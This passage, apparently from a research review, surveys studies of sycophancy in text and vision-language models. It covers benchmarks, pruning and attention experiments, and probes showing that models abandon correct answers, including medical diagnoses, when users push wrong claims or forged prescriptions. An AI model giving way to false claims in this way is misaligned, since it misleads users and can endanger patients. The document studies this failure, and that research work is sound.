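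Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate these abilities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let H be the share of conversations in which a model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how much more readily a model gives way to correct users than to incorrect ones, and a negative bias means that it gives way easily in general. A model that gives way to correct users 80% of the time and to incorrect users 20% of the time has a sensitivity of 1.7 and no bias. A model with rates of 95% and 79% accepts more corrections, but its sensitivity is only 0.8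 and its bias is −1.2.

The study tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. A scripted user then disagreed, claimed authority, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were the most discerning, with sensitivities of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations, regardless of who was right. It changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so its answers were not generally unstable.

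Five of the seven models were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, although they could not consult the book. Four of the seven also became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have found this easier. More forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede. This difference between citations and forceful wording fits in-context updating fairly well, because a citation resembles evidence and insistence does not.

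Basta and colleagues then tested the models as customer-support agents. The policy allowed them to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B, each completed 960 conversations without making an unauthorised change. Making the change would have pleased the user, so Llama's near-total deference on factual questions did not reflect a general tendency to please users. But training to obey system instructions could explain Llama's behaviour here just as well as careful weighing of evidence could.

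### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Behaviour that looks similar can have different causes inside a model. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for shared components in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it gave way to an unsupported suggestion or doubt from the user. For each weight w, one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts, they calculated

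pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where the loss ℓ is higher when the sycophantic answer is less probable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if w became zero, so a high score marks a weight that supports sycophancy. After protecting weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, the researchers set the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining weights to zero. This was about one in ten million.

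On new questions, Llama gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen did so 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location barely changed either rate. General performance mostly held up, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the operation had not destroyed their ability to use context.

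But it had weakened the models' response to reliable sources, none of which appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The table shows, in log-odds, how far claims moved the models towards the suggested answer.

| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
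| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The intervention reduced the influence of a reliable source's correct answer by 53% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, and that of a user's wrong answer by 35% and 42%, respectively. It therefore made both models less responsive to useful information, though in Qwen it reduced sycophancy somewhat more than it reduced useful updating.

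The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the resulting weights, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original set. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1% with that set. But repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced 70% of the weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. Sycophancy and source-based updating therefore overlap less than half as much as two selections for the same behaviour, so some components may respond specifically to users.

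The account may also apply only to factual sycophancy. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their conduct. Approval-seeking could still explain those behaviours, even if factual deference comes mostly from updating on what the user says. Both models had already been post-trained, so the shared weights cannot show whether preference training strengthened the mechanism.

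### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary the training as well as the source of the claim. Researchers could train two copies of one base policy on preference data that differ only in whether they reward agreement with users. They could then present the same claims to both copies and the base policy, attributing each claim in turn to a user, a neutral third party and a well-supported source.

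If preference training teaches models to seek approval, rewarding agreement should increase users' influence but barely change that of other sources. If preference training instead makes models trust their context more in general, every source should gain influence. If excessive updating comes mainly from earlier training, the base policy should already update too much, and the two copies should differ little.

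Blank and colleagues have already trained models that could be used for a first version of this test. They trained one OLMo 3 model on delta-learning pairs and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. Swapping the labels almost eliminated the second model's sycophancy. In the test conversations, only users raised objections. Repeating the conversations with objections from third parties and reliable sources would show whether the swapped labels removed a special deference to users or made the model reluctant to accept any correction. A full test would need preferences from human raters.

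## Tests in which the user contradicts the image

In most of the text experiments, a model could check a user's claim only against what it had learned in training. When the question is about a picture, the prompt contains the evidence against the claim, but this does not seem to make models better at resisting it. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues found considerably more sycophancy with images than with text alone, a difference they called the "sycophantic modality gap".

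### The standard design

The usual test has two turns, as in the exchange about the pedestrian crossing. The model correctly answers a question about an image, and the user then contradicts the answer without offering evidence.

The correct first reply is meant to show that the model could read the image before the user objected, but some correct replies are guesses. Suppose a model can read half the images and guesses among four options on the rest. It will answer 62.5% correctly, and a fifth of those answers will be guesses. It is not obviously a mistake for the model to give up a guess when the user objects.

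Other tests put the user's error in the first message. In a leading-question test, the user includes a wrong answer in the question, so the model has no earlier answer to keep or change, and the claim may affect how it interprets the image. In a false-premise test, the user takes the error for granted while asking about something else. A model that answers without mentioning the error may have missed it or treated it as unimportant. Rates from these designs therefore measure different things.

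### The first benchmark

The crossing example comes from Li and colleagues' MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for vision-language models. It has 150 questions for each of ten simple visual tasks, such as counting, naming a colour or recognising a sport. After a correct answer, the user asks the model to choose a particular wrong option instead. The user may invite the model to consider the alternative (a suggestive request), gently say that the first answer was wrong (euphemistic), or reject the answer and demand a change (strong). The table gives average sycophancy rates for eight of the ten models.

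| Model | Suggestive | Euphemistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 87.0% | 25.7% | 93.7% |
| InternVL-1.5 2B | 75.6% | 66.8% | 98.1% |
| InternVL-1.5 26B | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 1.8B | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B | 41.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4V | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% |

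The most effective tone varied by model. GPT-4V and Gemini gave way most often to the strong tone, and LLaVA-1.5 to the mildest. Under the strong tone, GPT-4V gave up 81% of its correct answers on counting but only 56% of those on objects' attributes. Models may be less confident in their counts, although the benchmark did not measure confidence. Li and colleagues' own explanation is weak attention to the image in the models' upper layers.

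They also conclude that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. They base this on two pairs of models, but in one pair the larger model gave way less often under the strong tone. Repeating the request over five rounds raised the rates of the three models tested by less than five percentage points. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates describe an early generation.

### Hints that come with the question

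In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) put the user's claim in the same message as the question. They cite an earlier study in which Zhao and colleagues added leading queries to standard vision-language benchmarks and found that accuracy fell substantially. PENDULUM uses new, deliberately difficult material, with 2,003 questions about 751 images. The images fall into six groups: camouflaged objects, confusing perspectives, visual puzzles, unusual lettering, the researchers' own photographs, and pictures from existing datasets.

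Each question has three versions, one with no hint, one with a correct hint and one with a wrong hint, such as "I see a wolf there" for a picture of a dog. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on about 99% of a sample of 200. The published figures for changed answers are shares of all questions. Dividing them by the share of questions that each model got right or wrong without a hint gives approximate sycophancy and correction rates, respectively.

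| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 26% | 49% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 48% | 46% |

Janus-Pro responded to hints about equally often whether they were right or wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini accepted right hints far more often than wrong ones, so they were probably checking hints against the image. However, GPT-5's low sycophancy rate may be unreliable, because its published accuracy is the same with wrong hints as with no hints in all six groups of images. If wrong hints made it lose some correct answers, it must have gained exactly as many others in every group. That is unlikely, so one set of figures may contain an error.

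The effect of a hint varied greatly between groups of images. On puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a wrong one, so it was almost entirely copying the user. On unusual lettering, it scored between 77% and 82% in all three conditions. The model seems to defer when it can't work out the answer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. A wrong hint lowered its score by 24 points on pictures from existing datasets, where it scored 69% without a hint, but by only 5 points on camouflaged objects, which were harder for it (48% without a hint).

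### Disputed moral judgments

Some questions about images require judgment as well as perception. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disagreed with whatever the model answered. They used 1,264 real photographs from the Moralise dataset and 600 synthetic images from MM-MoralBench.

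GPT-4o changed 2.5% of its verdicts on the photographs and 8.7% on the synthetic images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 3.6% and 6.2%. Open models changed an average of 34% on the photographs and 43% on the synthetic images, and InternVL3.5-38B changed more than 60% in both sets. But Qwen-VL-Max, which is also proprietary, like GPT-4o and Gemini, changed 48% of its verdicts on the synthetic images.

These figures count every change of verdict, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not sycophancy rates in the sense used so far. After the user disagreed, every model became less accurate on the photographs, but several became more accurate on the synthetic images. The study also reports that most models moved from "morally right" to "morally wrong" more often than the reverse. This means they became more likely to condemn the behaviour in the picture, not that their judgments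 became less accurate.

After the user disagreed, Qwen2-VL-2B called the behaviour wrong in 99.9% of the photographs. About half of its first verdicts had already been "morally wrong", so deferring to the user would have meant reversing those. The model had apparently switched to giving one answer instead of deferring, but the study's measure still counts its changed verdicts as sycophancy.

### Medical images

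*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images from 18 clinical departments. Each prompt included a wrong diagnosis with the question and gave one of nine reasons for believing it, such as an online search or a senior doctor's opinion. The researchers kept only prompts that had induced sycophancy in preliminary trials, so the results show how models respond to unusually effective pressure.

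EchoBench defines its sycophancy rate as the share of all answers that match the user's wrong option, including answers to questions the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 59.2%. Without the user's opinion, it answered 66.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly. Even if it agreed with the user on every question in that 33.7%, it must have abandoned a correct answer on at least another 25.5% of all questions. It therefore gave up between 38% and 89% of its correct answers.

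The same calculation is much less conclusive for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest rate of the proprietary models at 46.0%. It may have abandoned anywhere from 5% to 81% of its correct answers. LLaVA-Med, a model trained for medicine, abandoned at least 96% of its correct answers. According to the abstract, most medical models had rates above 95%, but only two of the four did, and the other two had rates of 77% and 58%.

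How often a model agreed with a wrong diagnosis depended on the reason given for it. GPT-4.1 agreed with 67% of wrong diagnoses when a medical student deferred to an authority figure, and with 66% when a patient trusted a hospital in a more developed region. It agreed with 50% when a physician was overconfident, and with 49% when a patient relied on the experience of friends or family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. These models gave more weight to an outside authority than to the user's own confidence, which fits the idea that they treat the user's message as evidence. Some older open models did the opposite. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, agreed most often with the overconfident physician.

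Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, likewise report that social cues and perceived authority can outweigh the evidence in pathology images. Better perception does not necessarily make a model less sycophantic. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six models on three medical datasets and found that the models least prone to hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) were the most sycophantic.

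Small open models abandon correct answers at some of the highest rates in longer conversations. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, 400 yes-or-no questions about real scans. A scripted user then asserted the opposite answer up to ten times, in some conversations with a forged prescription attached. The models abandoned 80% of their correct answers, ranging from 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B to almost 100% for MedGemma-4B, which Google trained for medical use. About two-thirds of the changes came after the first objection, and nearly all came within the first three.

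Two checks suggest that the models were responding to disagreement and not just guessing again. When a model's first answer was wrong, the messages in the same script expressed agreement with it, and three of the four models then changed their answer in only 7 to 21% of cases. The researchers also asked each question six times before applying any pressure, then repeated their main comparisons using only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time. The forged prescription still significantly affected both models that it had affected in the full comparisons.

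### Video

Sycophancy also appears in models that answer questions about video. In *Flattery in Motion*, Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025) built the VISE benchmark from 367 videos and 6,367 multiple-choice questions. They measured how often nine models abandoned correct answers under seven kinds of pressure. The average rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4o mini to 52% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 38%.

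A model's average can hide a weakness to one kind of pressure. GPT-4o mini gave way about 7% of the time when the user endorsed a wrong answer after its first reply, but 46% of the time when the opening question already contained the error. VideoChat-Flash changed only 3% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but 53% when the user endorsed a specific wrong answer. Rates also varied by type of question, averaging about 10% for questions about where something happened and 23% for questions about what would happen next, which the video may not answer.

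Larger models did better in VISE, unlike in MM-SY. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a rate of 45%, compared with 15% for the 72-billion version. But the researchers had used the smaller model to choose the videos, keeping those on which it was easily misled and hard to correct, which partly explains its high rate. InternVL 2.5 provides a fairer comparison, with a rate of 30% for the 8-billion version and 21% for the 26-billion version. Because of how the videos were chosen, all the rates in VISE are closer to worst cases than to typical behaviour.

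### How far newer models have improved

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of well-known models, tested five models that reason in writing before they answer. The models had to read clocks, interpret pathology slides, solve mathematics problems with figures and judge pictures designed to invite stereotypes. The results for each model include only questions it had answered correctly without pressure. The user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, either along with the question or after the model's first reply. The table shows how often the model's final answer matched the user's wrong one. The last two columns cover claims made after the first reply.

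| Model | Claim with the question, average | Claim after first reply, average | Bare statement | Expressed conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% | 40.3% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% | 31.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% | 68.1% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% | 58.4% | 42.1% |

Grok was much harder to sway once it had already answered, while Claude was somewhat easier, so a one-turn test can't replace a two-turn test. More surprisingly, simply stating the wrong answer usually worked better than expressing confidence in it, claiming authority or saying that other people agreed. We wouldn't expect this from a model that gave way to please an insistent user, or from one that weighed the strength of the evidence. A bare statement may work better because it reads like a fact supplied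 with the question, while "I'm confident" marks the answer as someone's opinion.

The models could often have answered correctly despite the pressure. When the researchers restored a model's earlier reasoning on the mathematics problems and let it answer again, 79.2% of its sycophantic answers became correct.

Progress is hard to measure because none of these studies repeated MM-SY's questions on newer models. GPT-4V gave up 31 to 57% of its correct answers to very simple questions. GPT-5 apparently gave up about 7% in PENDULUM, despite the harder images, which suggests that OpenAI's leading models improved. But the rates of 44 to 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the problem persisted in early 2026, at least on specialised images. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were the smaller, cheaper models of their generation, and none of these rates are for the later GPT-6 or Claude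 Fable 5 models.

### False premises and mistaken partners

People often misdescribe something in a picture while asking about something else. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,080 images to test how 20 models respond to such errors. Each conversation begins with three questions that describe an object correctly. The next seven all contain the same error, such as calling a train a bus.

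On average, models corrected errors about what an object was 56% of the time, errors about a visible property such as its colour 41% of the time, and errors about its location 15% of the time. They wrongly objected to accurate descriptions in only about 1% of replies. When the researchers tried different wrong words, models still corrected location errors less often than the other two kinds, but the gap between identity and property errors did not persist. The number of objects in the image and how much they overlapped made only a small difference.

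Ma and colleagues do not treat a failure to correct the user as sycophancy. If the image shows a train and the user asks how many windows "the bus" has, a helpful person might count the train's windows without mentioning the mistake. A model that does the same has not necessarily accepted the claim. A model that misses a swap of left and right may be poor at spatial relations. The rates measure how often models leave a user's mistake unchallenged, whatever the reason.

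Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and colleagues, *Sycophancy undermines epistemic vigilance in cooperative vision-language tasks*, in which models worked with a partner through dialogue and agreed with the partner even when their own image showed otherwise. Failing to point out the conflict does clearer harm in such a task than in casual conversation, because both sides may then rely on the mistaken description.

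### Text that contradicts the image

*Words or Vision* showed that captions and documents can also mislead models, open models more than proprietary ones. Claude Sonnet was the most robust model tested. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text more often when the text was wrong (29%) than when it was right (13%), so the model was not selecting the more reliable passages.

Later results are less uniform. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, showed six models 499 pictures of abnormal scenes, each with a sentence presented as external information rather than the user's view. The false sentences described what people would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the image alone and 7.9% with a false sentence. The other five models did better with the false sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%.

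Two things could explain that improvement. The prompts with text also told the models to prioritize the image, and a false sentence can draw attention to the unusual part of the scene. The low scores without any text also show that many errors came from the models' language priors rather than from a user or document. Ordinary pictures isolate the effect of the text better, because the normal expectation is correct for them. On these pictures, false sentences reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%, while vaguer versions of the same sentences had almost no effect.

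The results also depended on which model wrote the false text. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with the original sentences, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote, but 68.0% when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the abnormal pictures. The 7.9% score therefore does not measure how much GPT-5.1 trusts text in general.

In a further experiment, GPT-5.1 first described the image without seeing the false sentence, and a second call then weighed the description against the sentence. Accuracy rose to 84.2%, compared with 63.7% when the first call could see the sentence. Seeing the sentence evidently changed how the model described the image, not only which source it relied on.

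Tests on medical images show the same sensitivity to material around the image. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant clinical context or misleading text distorted models' answers. In another study they cite, signs of authority inside an image shifted models' judgments even when the models were told to ignore those signs.

Ahmed and colleagues combined user pressure with a forged prescription, a crude template with a wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. Attaching it raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 46% to 90% when the user claimed no authority. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the share of correct answers abandoned from 78% to 51% when the user cited specialists. The forgery seems to have led Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the scan. On questions it had first answered wrongly, it switched to the right answer against the user's wishes 70% of the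 time with the prescription and 47% without it.

Models sometimes adopted the user's answer even after rejecting the prescription as evidence. In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer, but it later switched to the user's answer in 40% of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 77%. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the document from the effect of what the user said about it.

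It may still matter that a false claim comes from the user. A caption usually comes with the question, whereas a user's objection comes after the model's answer, and this order can affect sycophancy. Ahmed and colleagues report that, in text-only medical conversations, Ping and colleagues found that fabricated sources increased sycophancy when they came with the question but reduced it once the model had answered. A fair comparison would put the same false sentence in the same place and change only its source, as Atwell and colleagues did in text. For images, researchers could repeat MM-SY's second turn and attribute the wrong answer to a caption, a stranger or the user.

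## Where the visual evidence is lost inside the model

When a user says that an occupied pedestrian crossing is empty and the model agrees, the model may have failed to detect the people, detected them with low confidence, or detected them clearly and agreed anyway. The reply looks the same in each case, so researchers examine the calculations that produce it to tell these possibilities apart.

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which updates the vector for every token. Researchers often study these vectors with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as the colour of a car in the image. They usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information. To find out whether the model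 uses that information, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that image tokens usually come before the question, and that each token can draw only on earlier ones. The image tokens therefore contain information only from the image, and a user's later objection cannot change them. If a model read the crossing correctly in the first round, the evidence is still there when it agrees that the crossing is empty. So when a model answers correctly and then gives in to the user in a two-turn test, a complete failure to see can explain the reversal only if the first answer was a lucky guess. This does not show how strong the evidence was, and it does not apply to models that read the user's claim before the image.

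### The same facts as an image and as text

Pi and colleagues measured their "sycophantic modality gap" with yes-or-no questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects. They replaced each image with a description that contained the answer, such as "An image of a boy wearing a blue shirt". They asked each question once without a user opinion and six times with one. In four of these six versions, the user tentatively agreed or disagreed with the right or the wrong answer. In the other two, the user objected to an answer already in the conversation. The flip rate is the share of responses that changed when the user's opinion was added.

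| Model | Flip rate with image | Flip rate with text |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.44% | 13.54% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.06% | 0.14% |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.56% | 5.00% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.68% | 2.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 8.47% | 0.76% |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.5% |

All six models changed their answers more often with images than with descriptions. A change can be from wrong to right, so the rate of change doesn't measure sycophancy. The models' scores with and without the user's suggestion are more informative. InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 683 out of 800 on images without an opinion and 440 when the user suggested the wrong answer. With descriptions it scored 795 both times, so the suggestion lowered its score only when the evidence was an image. Deference cannot explain the changes in GPT-4o's score on images, which rose from 677 to 714 when the user suggested the wrong answer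 and fell to 632 when the user suggested the right one.

A description is also easier for the model to use than an image, because it states the relevant fact and leaves out most other details, while the model has to find that fact in the image itself. The comparison therefore shows that models hold on to a fact more firmly when they read it as a sentence, but they might hold on to it just as firmly if an image showed it as clearly.

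Pi and colleagues attribute the gap to limited visual training, not to human feedback. Like *Words or Vision*, they point to the imbalance between text and image data. They argue that this imbalance leaves a model less confident about images and therefore easier to sway.

To test this explanation, they lowered the resolution of the images, using a wider set of questions than before. At a sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose from 19.5% to 22.2% in InternVL2-8B, from 11.1% to 12.5% in InternVL2-Llama3-76B and from 18.6% to 22.3% in LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B. At a quarter of the original resolution, it rose from 11.0% to 12.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and barely changed in Qwen2-VL-72B. The direction fits the explanation, but the effects are small. The lower resolution may not have made the models much less certain, since InternVL2-Llama3-76B's score when the user gave no opinion did not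 change. Pi and colleagues did not measure confidence directly or vary the amount of visual training.

### How uncertainty and preference training could combine

Limited visual training and preference training may both contribute to sycophancy about images. Preference training changes a model's answers most when the model is divided between them. If limited visual training leaves the model less certain about images than about text, the same reward for agreement should therefore increase sycophancy more for images. This is an inference, since neither Pi and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues measured the two effects together.

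Suppose that, before preference training, a model accepts 4% of false claims about text descriptions and 15% of false claims about images. If the training triples the odds of agreeing in both cases, the rates become 11% and 35%, and the gap grows from 11 percentage points to about 24. The odds of agreeing are still about 4.2 times as high with images as with text. Researchers could check whether this ratio changes by repeating the comparison on versions of one model saved before and after preference training. If the ratio grew, preference training would have had an effect specific to images.

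### Wrong reports on chest X-rays

*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) makes the most direct argument that models are uncertain. The study gave four models chest X-rays paired with written reports and asked whether each image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. In 972 of the pairs the report was wrong, for example because it described disease in a normal chest. No model ever answered that the image contradicted the report. Qwen2-VL answered that the image supported the report at least 99% of the time, while the two LLaVA models often failed to answer in the required form.

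Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the models detect the conflict without reporting it, and concluded that InternVL2-8B registers an unresolved doubt and has no hidden correct answer. Probes could distinguish correct from incorrect pairs, but only with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.65. The researchers then took the average difference between InternVL2-8B's vectors for the two kinds of pair and added it to the model's calculations at increasing strengths. If the model had detected contradictions without reporting them, this should have made it start reporting them. It never did, although its "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. When the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option, the model chose "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of the wrong reports in any group, compared with 1.3% of the correct ones.

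The experiment is stronger evidence against concealment than for uncertainty. The researchers did not check whether the models could read these X-rays, so the results could also mean that they couldn't. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that measures how well an image matches a text, distinguished the pairs with an AUC of 0.595, not much worse than the probe. Adding such a weak signal to the model's calculations might not make it contradict a report, even if it had detected a contradiction. Qwen2-VL also supported nearly all the wrong reports, which does not look like uncertainty.

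With everyday objects, a forced choice can give a very different result. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's tendency to say yes when asked whether an object is in a picture, even when it isn't. The model's internal state seemed to reflect the object's absence, and the model answered almost perfectly when the question offered a choice, such as a lamp or a dog. In easy pictures like these, the wrong answer comes partly from the form of the question. Neither experiment included a user's opinion.

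### Attention to the image

A model might also lose visual evidence by giving the image too little weight when it writes the reply. Pi and colleagues measured the share of attention going to the image before and after adding a user's opinion. At the tenth layer, it fell to 59% of its earlier level, and the share going to text fell to 66%. Some decline is inevitable because the opinion adds tokens that compete for attention. The larger fall for the image suggests that it lost weight relative to the text, but the difference is modest.

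In the MM-SY study, Li and colleagues compared the original LLaVA-1.5 with two versions they had trained to resist users' false claims, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. They trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would give in to the user. The probes reached an AUC of about 0.65 by layer 11 in all three versions. In the two trained versions, the AUC kept rising to a peak of about 0.75 at layer 31 of 32. These versions also gave more attention to image tokens than the original did, but only after layer 15. The increase was larger in the DPO version, which was the less sycophantic of the two.

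Li and colleagues use these results to explain sycophancy as weak attention to the image in the upper layers. The probes are limited evidence for this explanation because they predict the model's decision and do not measure what it sees. A decision is easier to predict near the output, wherever in the model it forms. The difference in attention could also be a side effect of training the model to keep its first answer.

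They therefore changed attention directly, without further training. Before the model converted attention scores into weights, they raised each image token's score from e to e + λ|e|, where λ sets the strength of the increase. The table shows the effect on accuracy before the user objects and on the sycophancy and correction rates.

| Model | Layers changed | Accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
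|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| | 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| | 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| | 1–16 | 43.8% | 51.7% | 11.0% |
| | 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% |
| | 1–16 | 62.9% | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| | 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

Changing the lower layers reduced LLaVA-1.5 almost to guessing on the four-option questions, so its low sycophancy rate in that row means little. Changing the upper layers preserved its accuracy and reduced sycophancy by 30 points, which shows that attention in those layers affects sycophancy.

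The result does not show that too little attention to the image caused the sycophancy, because raising the image's share of attention also lowers the share left for the user's message. The model may simply have become less responsive to the user, and the correction rates support this reading. LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of true corrections fell by 32 points, about as much as its acceptance of false ones. The two drops were also about equal for InstructBLIP. A model that had started to check claims against the picture should have become better at telling true corrections from false ones. A useful control would reduce attention to the user's message by the same amount and spread the difference over other tokens.

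A model can use visual information even when it pays little attention to the image, because its earlier computations can carry that information forward. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) cut off models' access to the image while they were answering but kept everything they had already computed. The models depended less on direct access when the prompt stated the necessary details as text. Even with identical text, their dependence varied with whether they could use the image while processing the question. By the second round of the crossing exchange, the conversation contains the model's statement that there are three people, so the model could maintain its answer with little further attention to the photograph.

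### Evidence that the model encodes but does not use

Even when the user makes no false claim, models give wrong answers about things their internal vectors represent correctly. Veikherman and colleagues measured how often this happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by asking for the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

The first probe converts the vector of each image token into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. For a yellow car, it checks whether "yellow" ranks above the other colours in the tokens that cover the car. A second probe uses attention to check whether the model has located the car. When the models answered wrongly, both probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen.

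These estimates could be too high, because a probe sometimes finds evidence that is not there. To allow for this, the researchers added noise to the object in each image and ran the probes again. Let N be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence in the original image, and N₋ the share after the noise. Then

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − N / N₋.

Let L be the true share of errors without evidence, and r the rate at which the probes correctly classify evidence as absent. N must be at least L × r, so L is at most N / r. The researchers assume that r is at least N₋, meaning that the probes classify evidence as absent at least as often when it is truly absent as when noise has only obscured it. L is then at most N / N₋, so evidence is present in at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's.

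If the evidence is present but unused, drawing the model's attention to it should help. The researchers used human annotations to locate the object and increased the model's attention to that part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained, and a model normally has to find the object without annotations.

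In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for visual evidence in a model's final layer by training a separate system to redraw the original picture from that layer's image tokens. They trained this system only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would lead it to add an extra leg to an animal. They then applied it to the pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Three models had almost always failed on these pictures, but the reconstructions showed the altered number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B.

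The paper concludes that the models encode the visual evidence but fail to use it. The reconstructions show that the information survives to the last layer, but possibly only as a layout of shapes. A photograph of a five-legged dog contains the number five in the same sense, but someone still has to count the legs. The models may therefore have failed at counting, which is arguably part of seeing.

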